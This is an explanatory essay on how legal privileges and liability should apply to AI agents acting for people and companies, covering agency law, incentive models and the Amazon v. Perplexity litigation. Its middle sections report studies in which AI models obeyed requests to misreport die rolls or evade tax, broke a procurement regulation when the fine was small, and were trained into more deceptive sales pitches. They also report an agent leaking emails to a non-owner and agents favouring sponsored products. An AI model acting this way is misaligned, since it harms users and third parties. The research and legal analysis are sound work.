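# Which human legal privileges should extend to AI agents acting for people and companies

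## What legal privileges are and why they were written for humans

A legal privilege is a freedom to act, or a protection from liability, that the law grants to some actors and could withhold from others. People may learn from what they read, express their opinions and take their skills to a competitor, and courts cannot convict them of many crimes unless they had a guilty mind. Judges and legislators made these rules for human beings. AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal with limited human supervision, now browse, buy and write code for people and companies. Courts have to decide which of these privileges cover the agents' actions.

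A company's employee is allowed to open a competitor's public website, read the prices, remember them and discuss them with colleagues. It is harder to say whether the company's AI agent may do the same a million times a day. An employee who opened one page every ten seconds for eight hours would read 2,880 pages, so the agent would read as much as about 350 such employees.

Permission for people to view a public website may not cover a bot that copies it in bulk. Compulife Software, which generates life insurance quotes online, sued competitors who had used a bot (a simple scraping program, not an AI agent) to copy quotes in bulk from its public website. In 2020 the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, reasoned that Compulife had given the world permission to view "as many quotes as is humanly possible", but that using a bot to collect an otherwise infeasible number might still be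 an improper way to acquire a trade secret (quoted by the law firm Proskauer in *Wholesale Scraping of Public Data May Be Trade Secret Misappropriation*, 2020). *Man vs Machine*, published by the legal news site Mondaq, explains that the individual quotes were not protected but the database as a whole might be, as a compilation, and that the copying could be improper without breaking any other law. On August 1, 2024, the same court held that scraping a public site can be misappropriation (Halligan, *Acquiring trade secrets through web-scraping*, 2024) and upheld liability for copying millions of quotes (Proskauer, *Court Rules That Scraping of Public Data by Competitor Constitutes Trade Secret Misappropriation*). The ruling concerned bulk copying by direct competitors, so it leaves open what an AI agent may read when it checks a few prices for a shopper.

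### Rights, privileges, powers and immunities

Lawyers use the word "right" for several different things, and the differences matter for AI agents. The standard way to separate them comes from the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld (1913), in *Fundamental Legal Conceptions*, who defined each legal position by what it implies for the other party:

- A right in the strict sense, or claim, matches someone else's duty. If a landowner has a right that a neighbour stay off the land, the neighbour has a duty to stay off.
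- A privilege is the absence of a duty. The landowner may walk on the land because no duty forbids it. An attack gives the victim a privilege of self-defence, since it ends the victim's ordinary duty not to use force on the attacker.
- A power is an ability to change legal relations. Someone who receives an offer can create a contract by accepting it, and someone who appoints an agent gives that agent the power to bind them.
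- An immunity is freedom from another's power. A stranger cannot sell the landowner's land.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the scheme as widely accepted, with scholarly quarrels about its details.

For the website case, the most useful distinction is between a privilege and a claim. Suppose the owners of a salad tell a guest to eat it if he can, but don't promise not to interfere. He does no wrong by eating it, and they do no wrong by holding on to the dish. Similarly, a visitor to a public website is free to read it but usually has no claim that the owner keep the page open. An argument that websites must admit people's agents because people have a right to read the web treats a privilege as a claim. Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity over a shopping agent depends partly on this distinction.

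In everyday legal speech, "privilege" covers more than its strict sense, which is the absence of a duty. A client who refuses to reveal a conversation with a lawyer has a privilege even in the strict sense, because the client has no duty to testify about it. The requirement of a guilty mind works more like an immunity, because the state has no power to convict without proof of one.

### Principals, agents and instruments

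The law already has many rules for people who act through others. The usual reference is the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a 2006 summary of the case law by the American Law Institute. Desai and Riedl (2026) set out its definition in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*. Agency arises when one person, the principal, agrees that another, the agent, will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents. The people the agent deals with for the principal are called third parties.

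Once that relationship exists, the agent's authorised acts count as the principal's. Employers are also liable for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their work. Dalley's *A Theory of Agency Law* explains that the law lets principals act through others but does not let them escape the consequences of their choices by doing so. A human agent can also be personally liable. In an example from *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025), an assistant with permission to spend $100 on a delivery spends $150, and owes the difference if the overspending went beyond the assistant's authority.

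Under the Restatement, a computer program cannot be a principal or an agent, and programs are at present "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Deborah DeMott, who led the drafting, explains in *Agency Law in Cyberspace* that only a person can be an agent, and that a person, whether a human or a company, can hold rights and owe duties. A program can do neither, so the law classes it with the typewriter, the calculator and the fax machine. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law for the states, also treats programs as tools, even though it uses the phrase "electronic agent". DeMott concedes that other fields of law draw the boundary differently. Maritime law, for example, sometimes holds a ship itself liable.

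Classifying software as a mere tool is harder on the user than classifying it as an agent would be. When an employee injures someone while on what lawyers call a frolic, the employer may owe nothing, because the employee was no longer doing the employer's work. A user whose program malfunctions has no such defence, even if neither the user nor the designer foresaw the malfunction.

It is uncertain how long the Restatement's classification will last. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) points to the words "at present" and notes that the Restatement cites a single article in support and none of the earlier scholarship against. Some scholars argue that if a program does a human agent's job with a human agent's discretion, it deserves the same legal treatment. Others reply that the relationship would be unrecognisable as agency, or that agency law would only complicate the courts' response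 when an algorithm does something unexpected. A middle view is that agency is a matter of degree, and that the case for applying it gets stronger as autonomy grows. Simon Chesterman's objection to that view, which Kolt quotes, seems the most persuasive. He argues that principals are not liable for acts beyond an agent's authority, so agency law would free users from liability exactly when a highly autonomous system had gone furthest out of control.

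Kolt uses concepts from agency law as an "analytic lens" on problems that arise whenever one party acts for another: the agent knows more than the principal, has discretion, may serve someone else's interests and may pass the work on. He does not ask courts to treat AI agents as legal agents. Desai and Riedl similarly read agency law as a list of harms for engineers to prevent.

Under the instrument rule, an agent is only a tool, so when a rival company's agent reads a website, the company is the one reading. The company may read the site, but the rule only settles who is responsible for the act, not how much of it the law allows. In Compulife, the court held the people behind the bot responsible, as the instrument rule requires, and still measured their permission by what people could do by hand.

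### The human traits behind the rules

In 1913, Hohfeld began his list of the facts that create a contract with each party being a human being. Companies made contracts then too, so his remark shows what a careful lawyer assumed more than what the law required. Kolt finds that agency law also developed around human beings, acting alone or through structures such as corporations. Lawmakers rarely say which human traits they have in mind, but four seem to matter most.

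Legal privileges written for humans rely partly on people's limited speed and memory. Compulife could show quotes to everyone without setting a limit on copying, because no visitor was going to copy the whole database by hand. Wages also discouraged copying. The court thought that collecting quotes manually was unlikely ever to be improper, so a competitor that hired 350 clerks to copy them might well have stayed within the law, but hardly anyone would have paid for that. A bot removes the expense that had helped protect the database without a written rule.

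A person also has only one body, so an engineer who joins a rival leaves the old employer and cannot join ten rivals at once. Software can multiply. Kolt describes AutoGPT, an early and rudimentary AI agent that could create further agents to help with its tasks, and cites research on agents that might call copies of themselves. Human agents generally may not appoint subagents unless the principal consents or an emergency leaves no time to ask. That restriction governs an occasional decision to bring in another person, but an AI agent might make the equivalent decision hundreds of times during one task.

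Fear of punishment also allows lawmakers to grant a freedom first and deal with abuse afterwards. Riedl and Desai point out that human agents face financial and even criminal penalties for misconduct, while software does not. Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, whom Kolt quotes, observe that robots "don't necessarily care about money" and will maximise whatever their programmers tell them to. A developer could try to build an agent that cares about its own funds, but that would give it interests that compete with its user's, which is the conflict that agency law exists to control. Kolt adds that AI agents often fail through incompetence, which the threat of punishment does not fix. Courts can still penalise the people behind the agent, but a privilege that relied on the actor's own caution then has to rely on those people's caution instead.

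The last trait is a mind with intentions. Many protections depend on what the actor knew or meant. Even an agent's authority does, because the test is what the agent reasonably believed the principal wanted. According to Kolt, it is an open scientific question how to establish what an AI agent "knows" and whether it reports this accurately. A court could ask what an AI agent knew or meant and have no reliable way to check the answer.

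Corporations also hold many of these privileges, though they are not human. A company has no body and no single mind, can outlive its founders, and can employ thousands of readers, yet it may speak, make contracts and study its rivals' websites. The law made this workable by treating employees' acts as the company's own. Because those employees were slow, impossible to copy, open to punishment and capable of intent, human limits still constrained what the company did. When a company works through AI agents, humans no longer perform those acts.

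### Three ways to treat an agent's act

**Attribution** treats the agent's act as the principal's own, so that the principal's privileges and liabilities both apply. *A Legal Framework for AI Agents*, a 2024 essay in Dean Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, holds that the model is a tool, its speech is the user's speech, and its actions, including crimes, are the user's actions. On the website, a million visits by the agent count as a million visits by the rival company, and are lawful if a single visit is. One advantage is that the company that profits from the reading also pays for any harm, as Dalley's reasoning would require. But the website's owner gave permission for use on a human scale, and attribution expands it without the owner's consent. Ball also makes an exception for a model that "wildly violates" the scope of its task. This exception restores the frolic defence, which DeMott's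 stricter version of the tool theory denies to users.

**Transfer** gives the agent a privilege in its own name, as if it were a human actor. The agent could read the website because readers are allowed to, no matter who sent the agent. The difference from attribution would show when the agent worked for several clients. A human consultant carries general experience from one job to the next, and an agent with its own privilege to learn could do the same, perhaps to the benefit of the developer, the company that trains the model or supplies the agent. But a privilege in Hohfeld's sense is the absence of a duty, so something that cannot owe duties gains nothing when a court declares it free of one. Unless the law also gave AI agents duties, and with them some form of legal personhood, the principal or the developer would be the one who gained the freedom.

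Under **withholding**, a privilege that covers an act done by a human does not cover the same act done through an agent. The rival could send employees to the website but not software. This rule is simple to state and protects the website's owner. In its strict form, it would also protect nobody in some cases, such as when it bars an agent from looking up one price for a person who cannot use a mouse or a screen.

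Courts can combine these approaches. In Compulife, the judges attributed the copying to the defendants and denied them the freedom to copy only where the copying exceeded what was humanly possible. Where that limit falls is unsettled, because a firm with 350 clerks can copy much more than one visitor can.

To choose among the treatments, a court or legislature first has to work out what the privilege is for. Freedom to read public websites, for example, lets customers compare prices and lets firms learn from one another. The court or legislature then has to ask whether that reason still applies when an agent does the reading. It plainly applies to a shopper's agent that compares ten insurers. It is much weaker for a bot that rebuilds a competitor's database, because the company running the bot gets the product while learning little about how to make a better one. It also matters whether the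 user, the developer, or third parties such as the website's owner and its other customers gain. Each treatment also rewards some conduct in users, developers and the models themselves. A limit on pages per agent, for example, gives a company a reason to split its reading among a thousand agents, while a limit on what the company may do with the copied prices does not.

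## How a legal rule changes what users, developers and models do

A rule that excuses or punishes harm done through AI agents affects three decisions. The principal decides whether to use an agent or a human. The developer decides how much to spend on safeguards and which behaviour to reinforce in training. Training strengthens whatever scores well, and companies tend to give high scores to what makes money. Extending a privilege to one agent that looks harmless may therefore lead to many more agents, built less carefully and trained differently.

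### The choice to delegate

Suppose a company reports unpaid bills to a credit bureau, and each mistaken report costs the person named in it $5,000. (All figures here are invented.) An employee costs the company $100 per report and makes a mistake in 1% of them, so the average harm is $50 per report and the total cost is $150. An AI agent costs the company $10 per report but makes a mistake in 4% of them, so the average harm is $200 and the total cost is $210.

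A company that cares only about money will prefer the agent when:

*agent's price + (agent's chance of harm × damages the company pays) < human's price + (human's chance of harm × damages the company pays)*

Employers generally pay for their employees' mistakes at work, so the employee costs the company the full $150. If the company also pays for the agent's mistakes, the agent costs $210 and the company keeps the employee. But if the law excuses harm done through agents, the agent costs the company only $10, so it switches to the agent.

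Now suppose a safeguard, such as a second check of the name and amount, costs $20 a report and cuts the agent's error rate to 1%.

| Who does the report | Price | Average harm | Company's cost if it pays for harm | Company's cost if the law excuses agents' harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | $100 | $50 | $150 | $150 |
| Agent without safeguard | $10 | $200 | $210 | $10 |
| Agent with safeguard | $30 | $50 | $80 | $30 |

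A company that must pay for harm will buy the safeguard and use the agent, at $80 a report. If the law excuses the company from paying, it will use the agent without the safeguard, which would cost $20 a report and save the company nothing. Over 1,000 reports, skipping the safeguard saves the company $20,000 and costs the people it reports an extra $150,000. A ban on agents would also prevent that loss, but the company would go back to using employees, who cost $150 a report and make just as many mistakes as the agent with the safeguard.

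This result holds even if agents are no worse than people. If the agent erred 1% of the time from the start and the $20 safeguard cut that to 0.1%, the safeguard would prevent $45 of harm per report, but the excused company still wouldn't buy it.

Such an excuse can exist even if legislators never voted for it. If a victim has to prove that someone intended harm, a company that intended none may pay nothing for what its software did, unless the court applies an objective standard.

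Partial liability can also fail. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) points out that a principal may be abroad, hard to find or too poor to pay, and that it can be hard to tell whose agent did the damage when agents copy themselves and call on other companies' agents. Suppose the credit-reporting company expects to pay for only one mistake in ten. The agent then costs $30 a report without the safeguard and $35 with it, so the company leaves the safeguard out. With these figures, the safeguard is worth buying only if the company expects to pay for more than about 13% of the harm. A user with only $500 to lose faces the same costs of $30 and $35, even if victims trace every mistake.

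### Experiments on delegation and dishonesty

In the model, the principal cares only about money. But most people also dislike thinking of themselves as cheats, which restrains them even when nobody would catch them. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether handing a task to a machine weakens that restraint.

In their first study, 597 people watched ten die rolls on a screen and reported the results, or had a machine report them, for one cent per point. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35. An honest participant therefore earned 35 cents, and one who reported ten sixes earned 60. The researchers compared four ways of reporting:

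| Way of reporting | What the participant decided | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| In person | Each number | 95% |
| Rules for a machine | Which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Training examples | Which of three datasets to train on: honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest | About 50% |
| A goal for a machine | A point on a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | About 15% |

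In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty rates were almost the same as in the first study. The researchers' explanation is that someone writing rules has to spell out the lie (if the roll is a two, report a six), while someone turning a dial can leave it to the machine.

AI agents also take goals and choose the means, but their users usually give instructions in words. When participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, only about 25% asked for any cheating, roughly the same share as with the written rules. They asked human agents to cheat about as often as they asked machines. So the very low honesty among people who used the dial may not carry over to users of a typical AI agent, though it may well apply to a product that offers its user a profit setting.

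The human and machine agents differed much more in how they responded to requests for outright cheating. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a summary by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, which led the research, reports that people obeyed 42% of these requests and GPT-4 obeyed 93%. In a second game, participants earned money and then declared it for a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. There people obeyed 26% of the requests for full evasion and GPT-4 obeyed 61%. The people who refused did so even though obeying would have earned them a bonus. Köbis and colleagues then repeated the die-roll test on four models and found that Llama 3.3 obeyed 79% of the time and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 98%. Three of the four still usually obeyed after most kinds of warning. The most effective warning was an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls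 at the end of the user's message, but it is hard to write such a ban in advance for every kind of dishonesty.

The law has benefited from these human refusals without having to require them. An employee who won't file a false report protects the person named in it, whether or not the employer would be liable. If a company replaces that employee with an AI agent that obeys, the same legal rule protects people less.

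Laboratory games can't show how often companies would cheat through agents. The participants had at most 25 cents to gain, nobody risked punishment, and cheating in the die-roll task took money only from the research budget. A dial marked "maximize profit" may also have suggested to some participants that the researchers didn't mind. Companies have lawyers and reputations, and their instructions to machines can leave written evidence. None of the experiments varied the legal rule, so they don't show how much liability would change behavior. Results also depend on the game. In a 2022 experiment, *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, delegation made people more cooperative. Selfish delegation isn't unique to machines either, since the same paper describes an earlier study in which people who delegated a decision about sharing money tended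 to choose human agents who would give away the least.

The comparison between interfaces is the best supported of these results, because the differences were large and appeared in both studies. It suggests that if the law excused principals who didn't know what their agent would do, it would reward them for giving vague instructions.

### Agents with nothing to lose

The law could let victims sue the agent itself. Cheong, Hua and colleagues argue in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that this wouldn't deter the agent, which has no income, reputation or freedom to lose. A court could award $5,000 against the credit-reporting agent, and the victim would collect nothing. If that award replaced the company's own liability, the company's cost would fall back to $10 a report and it would drop the safeguard, just as it would if the law excused it from liability.

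The law could require the company to deposit $5,000 for each agent. Victims would then have something to collect, but the company, rather than the agent, would take more care because it would want its deposit back.

Arbel and colleagues think that agents themselves could respond to incentives. They argue that an agent needs money and computing power to pursue its goals, so the threat of losing them would give it a reason to avoid causing harm, whether or not it is conscious. They ask readers to imagine a legal system in which Walmart could be liable for an employee's murderous rampage but the employee could not. The employee knows what he is planning and can easily stop himself, while Walmart would have to watch everyone. This argument works only if the agent's goals are stable enough for a future penalty to matter and a court can tell the agent from its copies. Arbel and colleagues accept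 both conditions and propose a new kind of company, run by AI agents, to meet them. Many current agents don't meet them, since an agent that starts up for one task and then disappears has no later earnings to lose.

*Superintelligence and Law (2026)* considers other sanctions, such as disabling an agent, cancelling its registration or modifying it, and finds them hard to design. As an alternative, it discusses building agents that obey the law even without sanctions.

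A penalty on the company can affect what an agent does, even though damages can't hurt the agent itself. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve language models recommend suppliers for a simulated company. A state regulation required environmentally certified vendors for large purchases, and the cheapest certified vendor charged $5,200, which was $2,400 more than the cheapest uncertified one. When the instructions stated the rule as a command and mentioned no penalty, ten of the models recommended a certified vendor every time. When the instructions added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100% to 34% and Gemma 4's from 100% to 48%, though five models stayed at 100%. Gemini 3 Flash returned to 100% when the instructions described a likely audit and a $7,200 fine.

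Each of these percentages comes from at most 25 trials, so small differences mean little, but a fall from 100% to 34% is far too large to be chance. Similarly, parents picked up their children late from day-care centres more often after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they took the fine as a price. For some models, a small penalty may be worse than a plain prohibition. If a legislature uses penalties, the expected fine has to exceed the gain from breaking the rule, or agents that weigh costs for their principals will recommend breaking it.

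The company also controls much of what the agent reads. When the regulation was worded neutrally, the fine was small and an employee mentioned an urgent deadline, no model complied with it more than 9% of the time. An instruction to obey all laws regardless of the user's request restored full compliance in only one model, Qwen 3.5 Flash. These models are newer than the ones Köbis and colleagues tested, so newer systems still sometimes put obedience ahead of the law. More helpfully for courts, the model mentioned the regulation in its stated reasoning in 96% of the violations. A company that keeps these records would find it hard to claim that nobody could have noticed. But Cheong and colleagues caution that a model's stated reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

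### Safeguards and training

In the credit-reporting example the company could buy the safeguard, but often only the developer can build it. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, apply the standard law-and-economics principle that liability should fall on whoever can avoid the accident at the lowest cost. A user may be unable to detect a dangerous defect in an agent, or to fix it once found, which favours making developers pay. Developers can answer that they don't know what their customers will do with an agent and so can't estimate the risk. Gabison and Xian conclude that developers and users should divide the liability by contract, once courts and legislators have made clear who is liable by default.

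If users pay for harm and can compare products, developers still have a reason to build safeguards. The safeguard saves a liable user $150 a report in expected damages, so a developer can charge $20 for it. If users can't tell a safe agent from an unsafe one, a developer can leave out the safeguard, charge the same price and keep the $20. Liability for developers would remove that advantage, but contracts could restore some of it. *Agents Aren't Agents*, an earlier draft of the paper by Cheong and colleagues, notes that providers often use their terms of service to cap their liability, require arbitration and rule out class actions. Such terms bind the user who accepted them, but not normally a stranger whose credit record the agent has damaged.

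In this example, whether liability exists matters more than which form it takes. Under a negligence rule, which makes people pay only if they failed to take reasonable care, a company that refused to spend $20 to prevent $150 of harm would almost certainly lose. It would pay $210 a report without the safeguard and $30 with it, so it would buy the safeguard. But the people harmed by the remaining 1% of mistakes would get nothing, and the court would need to know that the safeguard existed. Strict liability, which applies regardless of care, compensates those people and leaves it to the company to find safeguards.

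Without such a rule, the market may not reward honesty. In a supplementary study by Köbis and colleagues, participants chose among agents after seeing the agents' past die-roll reports, and they preferred the dishonest ones. They were more willing to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person.

Training can produce similar behaviour without anyone asking for it. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) had two small language models write sales pitches for real products, with instructions to stay truthful. Twenty simulated customers, played by another model, chose between pairs of pitches, and the researchers trained the models on the winners. One version of the training also taught the models to predict the customers' comments. After that version, Llama 3.1 8B's pitches beat those it wrote before training in about 56% of comparisons, and human judges preferred them at about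 the same rate. The share of its pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%. For Qwen3 8B the share rose from 0.91% to 1.27%, although its sales hardly improved.

These increases are small, but a seller that sends a million pitches would send about 3,200 more misleading ones at Llama's new rate. The results also varied when El and Zou trained the same models to write popular social media posts. The share of Qwen's posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, while Llama's fell from 7.78% to 5.53%.

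El and Zou observe that the public usually bears the losses from such deception unless a court holds the company liable. Liability would give the company a reason to change what it trains for. Suppose a misleading pitch earns $3 more per customer than an honest one but causes $5 in losses. A seller that must pay for those losses should count the pitch as $2 worse than the honest one and train against it, while a seller excused from paying should count it as $3 better. El and Zou didn't vary the legal rule, so this response by developers remains a prediction. The incentive also depends on someone detecting the misleading pitches, since a company can't easily train against losses it never hears about.

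### Divided loyalty

The argument so far has assumed that an agent works only for its user. In *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, Lee (2025) argues that the developer is also a kind of principal, because it keeps a "persistent, extensive, obscured, though incomplete influence" over what the agent does for the user. Lee thinks agency law lacks adequate tools for such a party, but would adapt that law rather than abandon it. In *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, Stocker and Lehr (2025) apply the term "shadow principals" to platform providers and advertisers as well.

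Cheong and colleagues describe how several parties can influence an AI agent. One company trains the model, another may host it and filter its inputs and outputs, and a third may write standing instructions that the user never sees, all before the user makes a request. A human broker might also favour whoever pays the highest commission, but the client hires the broker directly and outsiders can't alter the broker's reasoning. With AI agents, the conflict of interest can be built into the product. Cheong and colleagues cite a 2026 study of 23 models, most of which recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents. Outsiders can also exploit an agent. In another case the paper cites, an agent disclosed 124 emails containing sensitive personal data after someone other than its owner said the request was urgent.

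*Designing Loyalty* (Smith, Wu and King, 2026) uses Amazon's shopping agents as an example. "Buy for Me", introduced in 2025, can buy products from other companies' websites without the shopper leaving Amazon's app. The shopper gets more choice, and Amazon gets data about purchases from its competitors. Amazon also has a reason to steer shoppers towards its advertisers. Smith and colleagues don't show that it does, but they object that shoppers can't tell, because Amazon doesn't disclose to them how the agent weighs Amazon's own products against the alternatives.

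The case for granting an agent legal privileges for the user's sake is weaker when the agent also serves its developer. Suppose a shopper asks an agent to compare insurance policies. The agent finds two equally good ones, at $500 and $540, and recommends the $540 policy because the developer earns a $60 commission on it. If a court has ordered insurers to admit the agent because shoppers are free to compare prices, a freedom meant for the shopper has cost the shopper $40 and earned the developer $60. Attributing the agent's actions to the shopper hides this conflict, because it treats every page the agent reads as a page the shopper reads.

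One response is to limit the privilege to what the agent does for its user. It would then cover reading ten insurers' prices to answer the shopper's question, but not keeping those prices to build the developer's own comparison service. It is hard to prove whom the agent was serving, and the developer usually holds the standing instructions and the records, so it makes sense to put the burden of proof on the developer.

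Smith and colleagues think disclosure alone is too weak, since a shopper can't judge options that the agent never showed. They would also impose a duty of loyalty on developers and the companies that deploy agents, especially in high-stakes fields such as health and finance. In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner proposed the AI AGENT Act, which would forbid agents from benefiting their providers in ways that harm the user, but by August it was still a discussion draft.

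A duty of complete loyalty to the user would require an agent to ignore its developer's safety rules whenever the user asked. Cheong and colleagues warn that such an agent would be dangerous to everyone else. The credit-reporting company, for example, might want its agent to skip the second check, and the people it reports on are better off if the developer can refuse. A narrower duty that covers only commissions, advertising and the use of customers' data would let the developer insist on that check.

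## Entering websites and making contracts in someone's name

A shopping agent takes instructions from both its user and its developer, so when it enters a website, a court may have to decide which of them entered. *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the first federal appeals ruling on how US anti-hacking law applies to AI agents, was decided on that question. A similar question arises over who must pay for what the agent orders.

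### How Comet shops on Amazon

Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet. Like Chrome, it runs on the user's own computer, but it has an optional AI agent called the Assistant. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), a law firm's account of the case, explains how the Assistant works. If a user asks it to find a toaster on Amazon:

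1. The user's browser requests a page from Amazon's servers and displays it.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. Perplexity's servers send back instructions for navigating the site.
4. The Assistant carries them out in the browser, which requests the next page from Amazon.

Perplexity's servers determine the Assistant's actions, but only the browser exchanges data with Amazon. The Assistant can also work inside the user's password-protected account and place orders there.

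Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves and bar them from customer accounts, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). An agent can identify itself through the user-agent string, short text that a browser sends to each website it visits. Perplexity chose not to use a string that would reveal the Assistant, and Amazon alleged that it couldn't tell the Assistant's visits from a human customer's. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) reports that such a string would also have let Amazon block the Assistant.

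Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products could not enter its store. Amazon's complaint, quoted in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, alleges that Amazon put up a technical barrier on August 19, 2025, and that within 24 hours Perplexity released an update that evaded it. Amazon sued that November. It compared Perplexity to a trespasser who uses "code rather than a lockpick" (Insurance Journal, 2025). Perplexity called Amazon's legal threats bullying.

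### The March injunction

Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a 1986 federal anti-hacking law that carries criminal penalties and also lets victims sue. Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation, or beyond what Amazon had authorised, and thereby obtained information and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. Almost any computer connected to the internet counts as protected. Amazon also sued under a similar California law.

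On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues. She found strong evidence that Comet had entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon" (quoted in Search Engine Land). The order barred Perplexity's agents from customers' accounts and told Perplexity to delete the data collected there. It never took effect because the courts suspended it during the appeal (Ballard Spahr, 2026).

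Chesney's ruling rested on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in 2016. Power Ventures ran a website that gathered people's social media accounts in one place. With its users' permission, it entered their Facebook accounts, collected information and sent messages promoting itself. It continued after Facebook told it to stop. The court held that the users' permission was not enough once Facebook had withdrawn Facebook's permission. It compared the situation to someone borrowing a friend's key to a safe deposit box and bringing a shotgun to the bank. The bank may throw that person out even though the friend has consented to the visit.

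Kieran McCarthy, a lawyer who writes about web scraping, thinks Power Ventures is a poor comparison for Comet. In McCarthy (2026), *When Can Amazon Block an Agentic AI Service?*, he points out that Power Ventures was building a competing service from Facebook's data, while a Comet user is still shopping at Amazon and has only handed over part of the work. He also criticises Chesney for never asking whether an agent is more like a browser or a human assistant with a borrowed password.

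### The Ninth Circuit's reversal

At the hearing in June, the appeal judges asked what kind of thing the Assistant was. Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers, and added that much of the case depended on finding the right analogy, according to a report carried by Stockopedia. On August 4, 2026, the court rejected that analogy and vacated the injunction.

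The Ninth Circuit began with the word "access", which the Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) means entering a computer system or part of one. Perplexity's servers never communicated with Amazon's, so Perplexity had not entered directly. The Ninth Circuit then considered whether Perplexity had entered through the Assistant. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, and "whoever" means a person. Judge Milan Smith wrote, "However advanced the Assistant currently is, it is a tool, not a person" (quoted in McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The court concluded that the user had accessed Amazon with the Assistant's help.

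The point about persons doesn't decide the case by itself, because the statutory definition of "whoever" that the court cited includes corporations, and Perplexity is a corporation. Showing that the Assistant is a tool means it can't be the "whoever", but doesn't settle whether it was the user's tool or Perplexity's. The court decided whose tool it was by looking at where the browser was and who had set the task. Someone who thinks it matters more who chose each click could accept everything the court said about tools and still rule for Amazon.

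The court distinguished *Power Ventures* because the earlier opinion had mostly analysed authorisation and had assumed, without much discussion, that the company itself had accessed Facebook. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, the court also compared Comet with the browser extension in *Meta v. BrandTotal*, a 2022 case. The extension passively collected data that Meta had already sent to users. The Assistant was more active, but neither developer's servers communicated directly with the website's.

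The judges also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal law in favour of the accused. Under Amazon's reading, Comet's users might have committed a crime by helping Perplexity get in, and the court doubted that Congress meant to criminalise shopping with an AI browser. The California claim failed for the same reason as the federal one. The court also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon feared that the Assistant would choose worse products, but the court thought customers would blame the Assistant they had chosen to use.

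This is attribution, in which the agent's entry counts as the user's, and here it protected the developer. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that filed a brief supporting Perplexity, welcomed the result because fear of the CFAA had discouraged developers from making tools that let people use websites in new ways.

### Limits of the ruling

The court said it was not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". It decided only what counts as access on these facts, at an early stage of the case. It left open whether Amazon had withdrawn authorisation effectively, whether it had suffered $5,000 of loss, and whether other laws, such as tort law (civil wrongs), might make Perplexity liable. The court added in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

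Amazon petitioned for a rehearing, warning of "rogue actions and unintended consequences", which it said website owners are best placed to guard against (quoted in MLex, 2026). The court refused on September 10 (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint also accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with what Perplexity's servers did. The ruling depended on what those servers did and didn't do, so a finding against Perplexity on that point could weaken the ruling.

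On the evening before that filing, Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency. The Ninth Circuit's ruling doesn't forbid such blocks. In Hohfeld's terms, it recognised a privilege, because the CFAA probably imposes no duty on Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of Amazon, but it gave neither Perplexity nor its users a claim to be let in.

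### More autonomous agents

The panel left open whether the result would differ if the developer had more control over the agent or if the developer's servers communicated directly with the website's. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites* therefore advises developers that agents carry more risk if they don't send their requests through the user's computer.

Suppose a company offers the same toaster-buying service but runs the browser in its own data centre, using the shopper's password. The shopper might notice no difference, but the company's computers would be communicating with Amazon's, as Power Ventures' did with Facebook's. The distinction has some basis, because a company that stores a million passwords is a more tempting target for thieves than one that stores none. Amazon says Muse appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta says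 it keeps what users share in secure storage, where the agent can use it without seeing it. But if password storage is the danger, a rule about storing passwords would deal with it better than a rule about where the browser runs.

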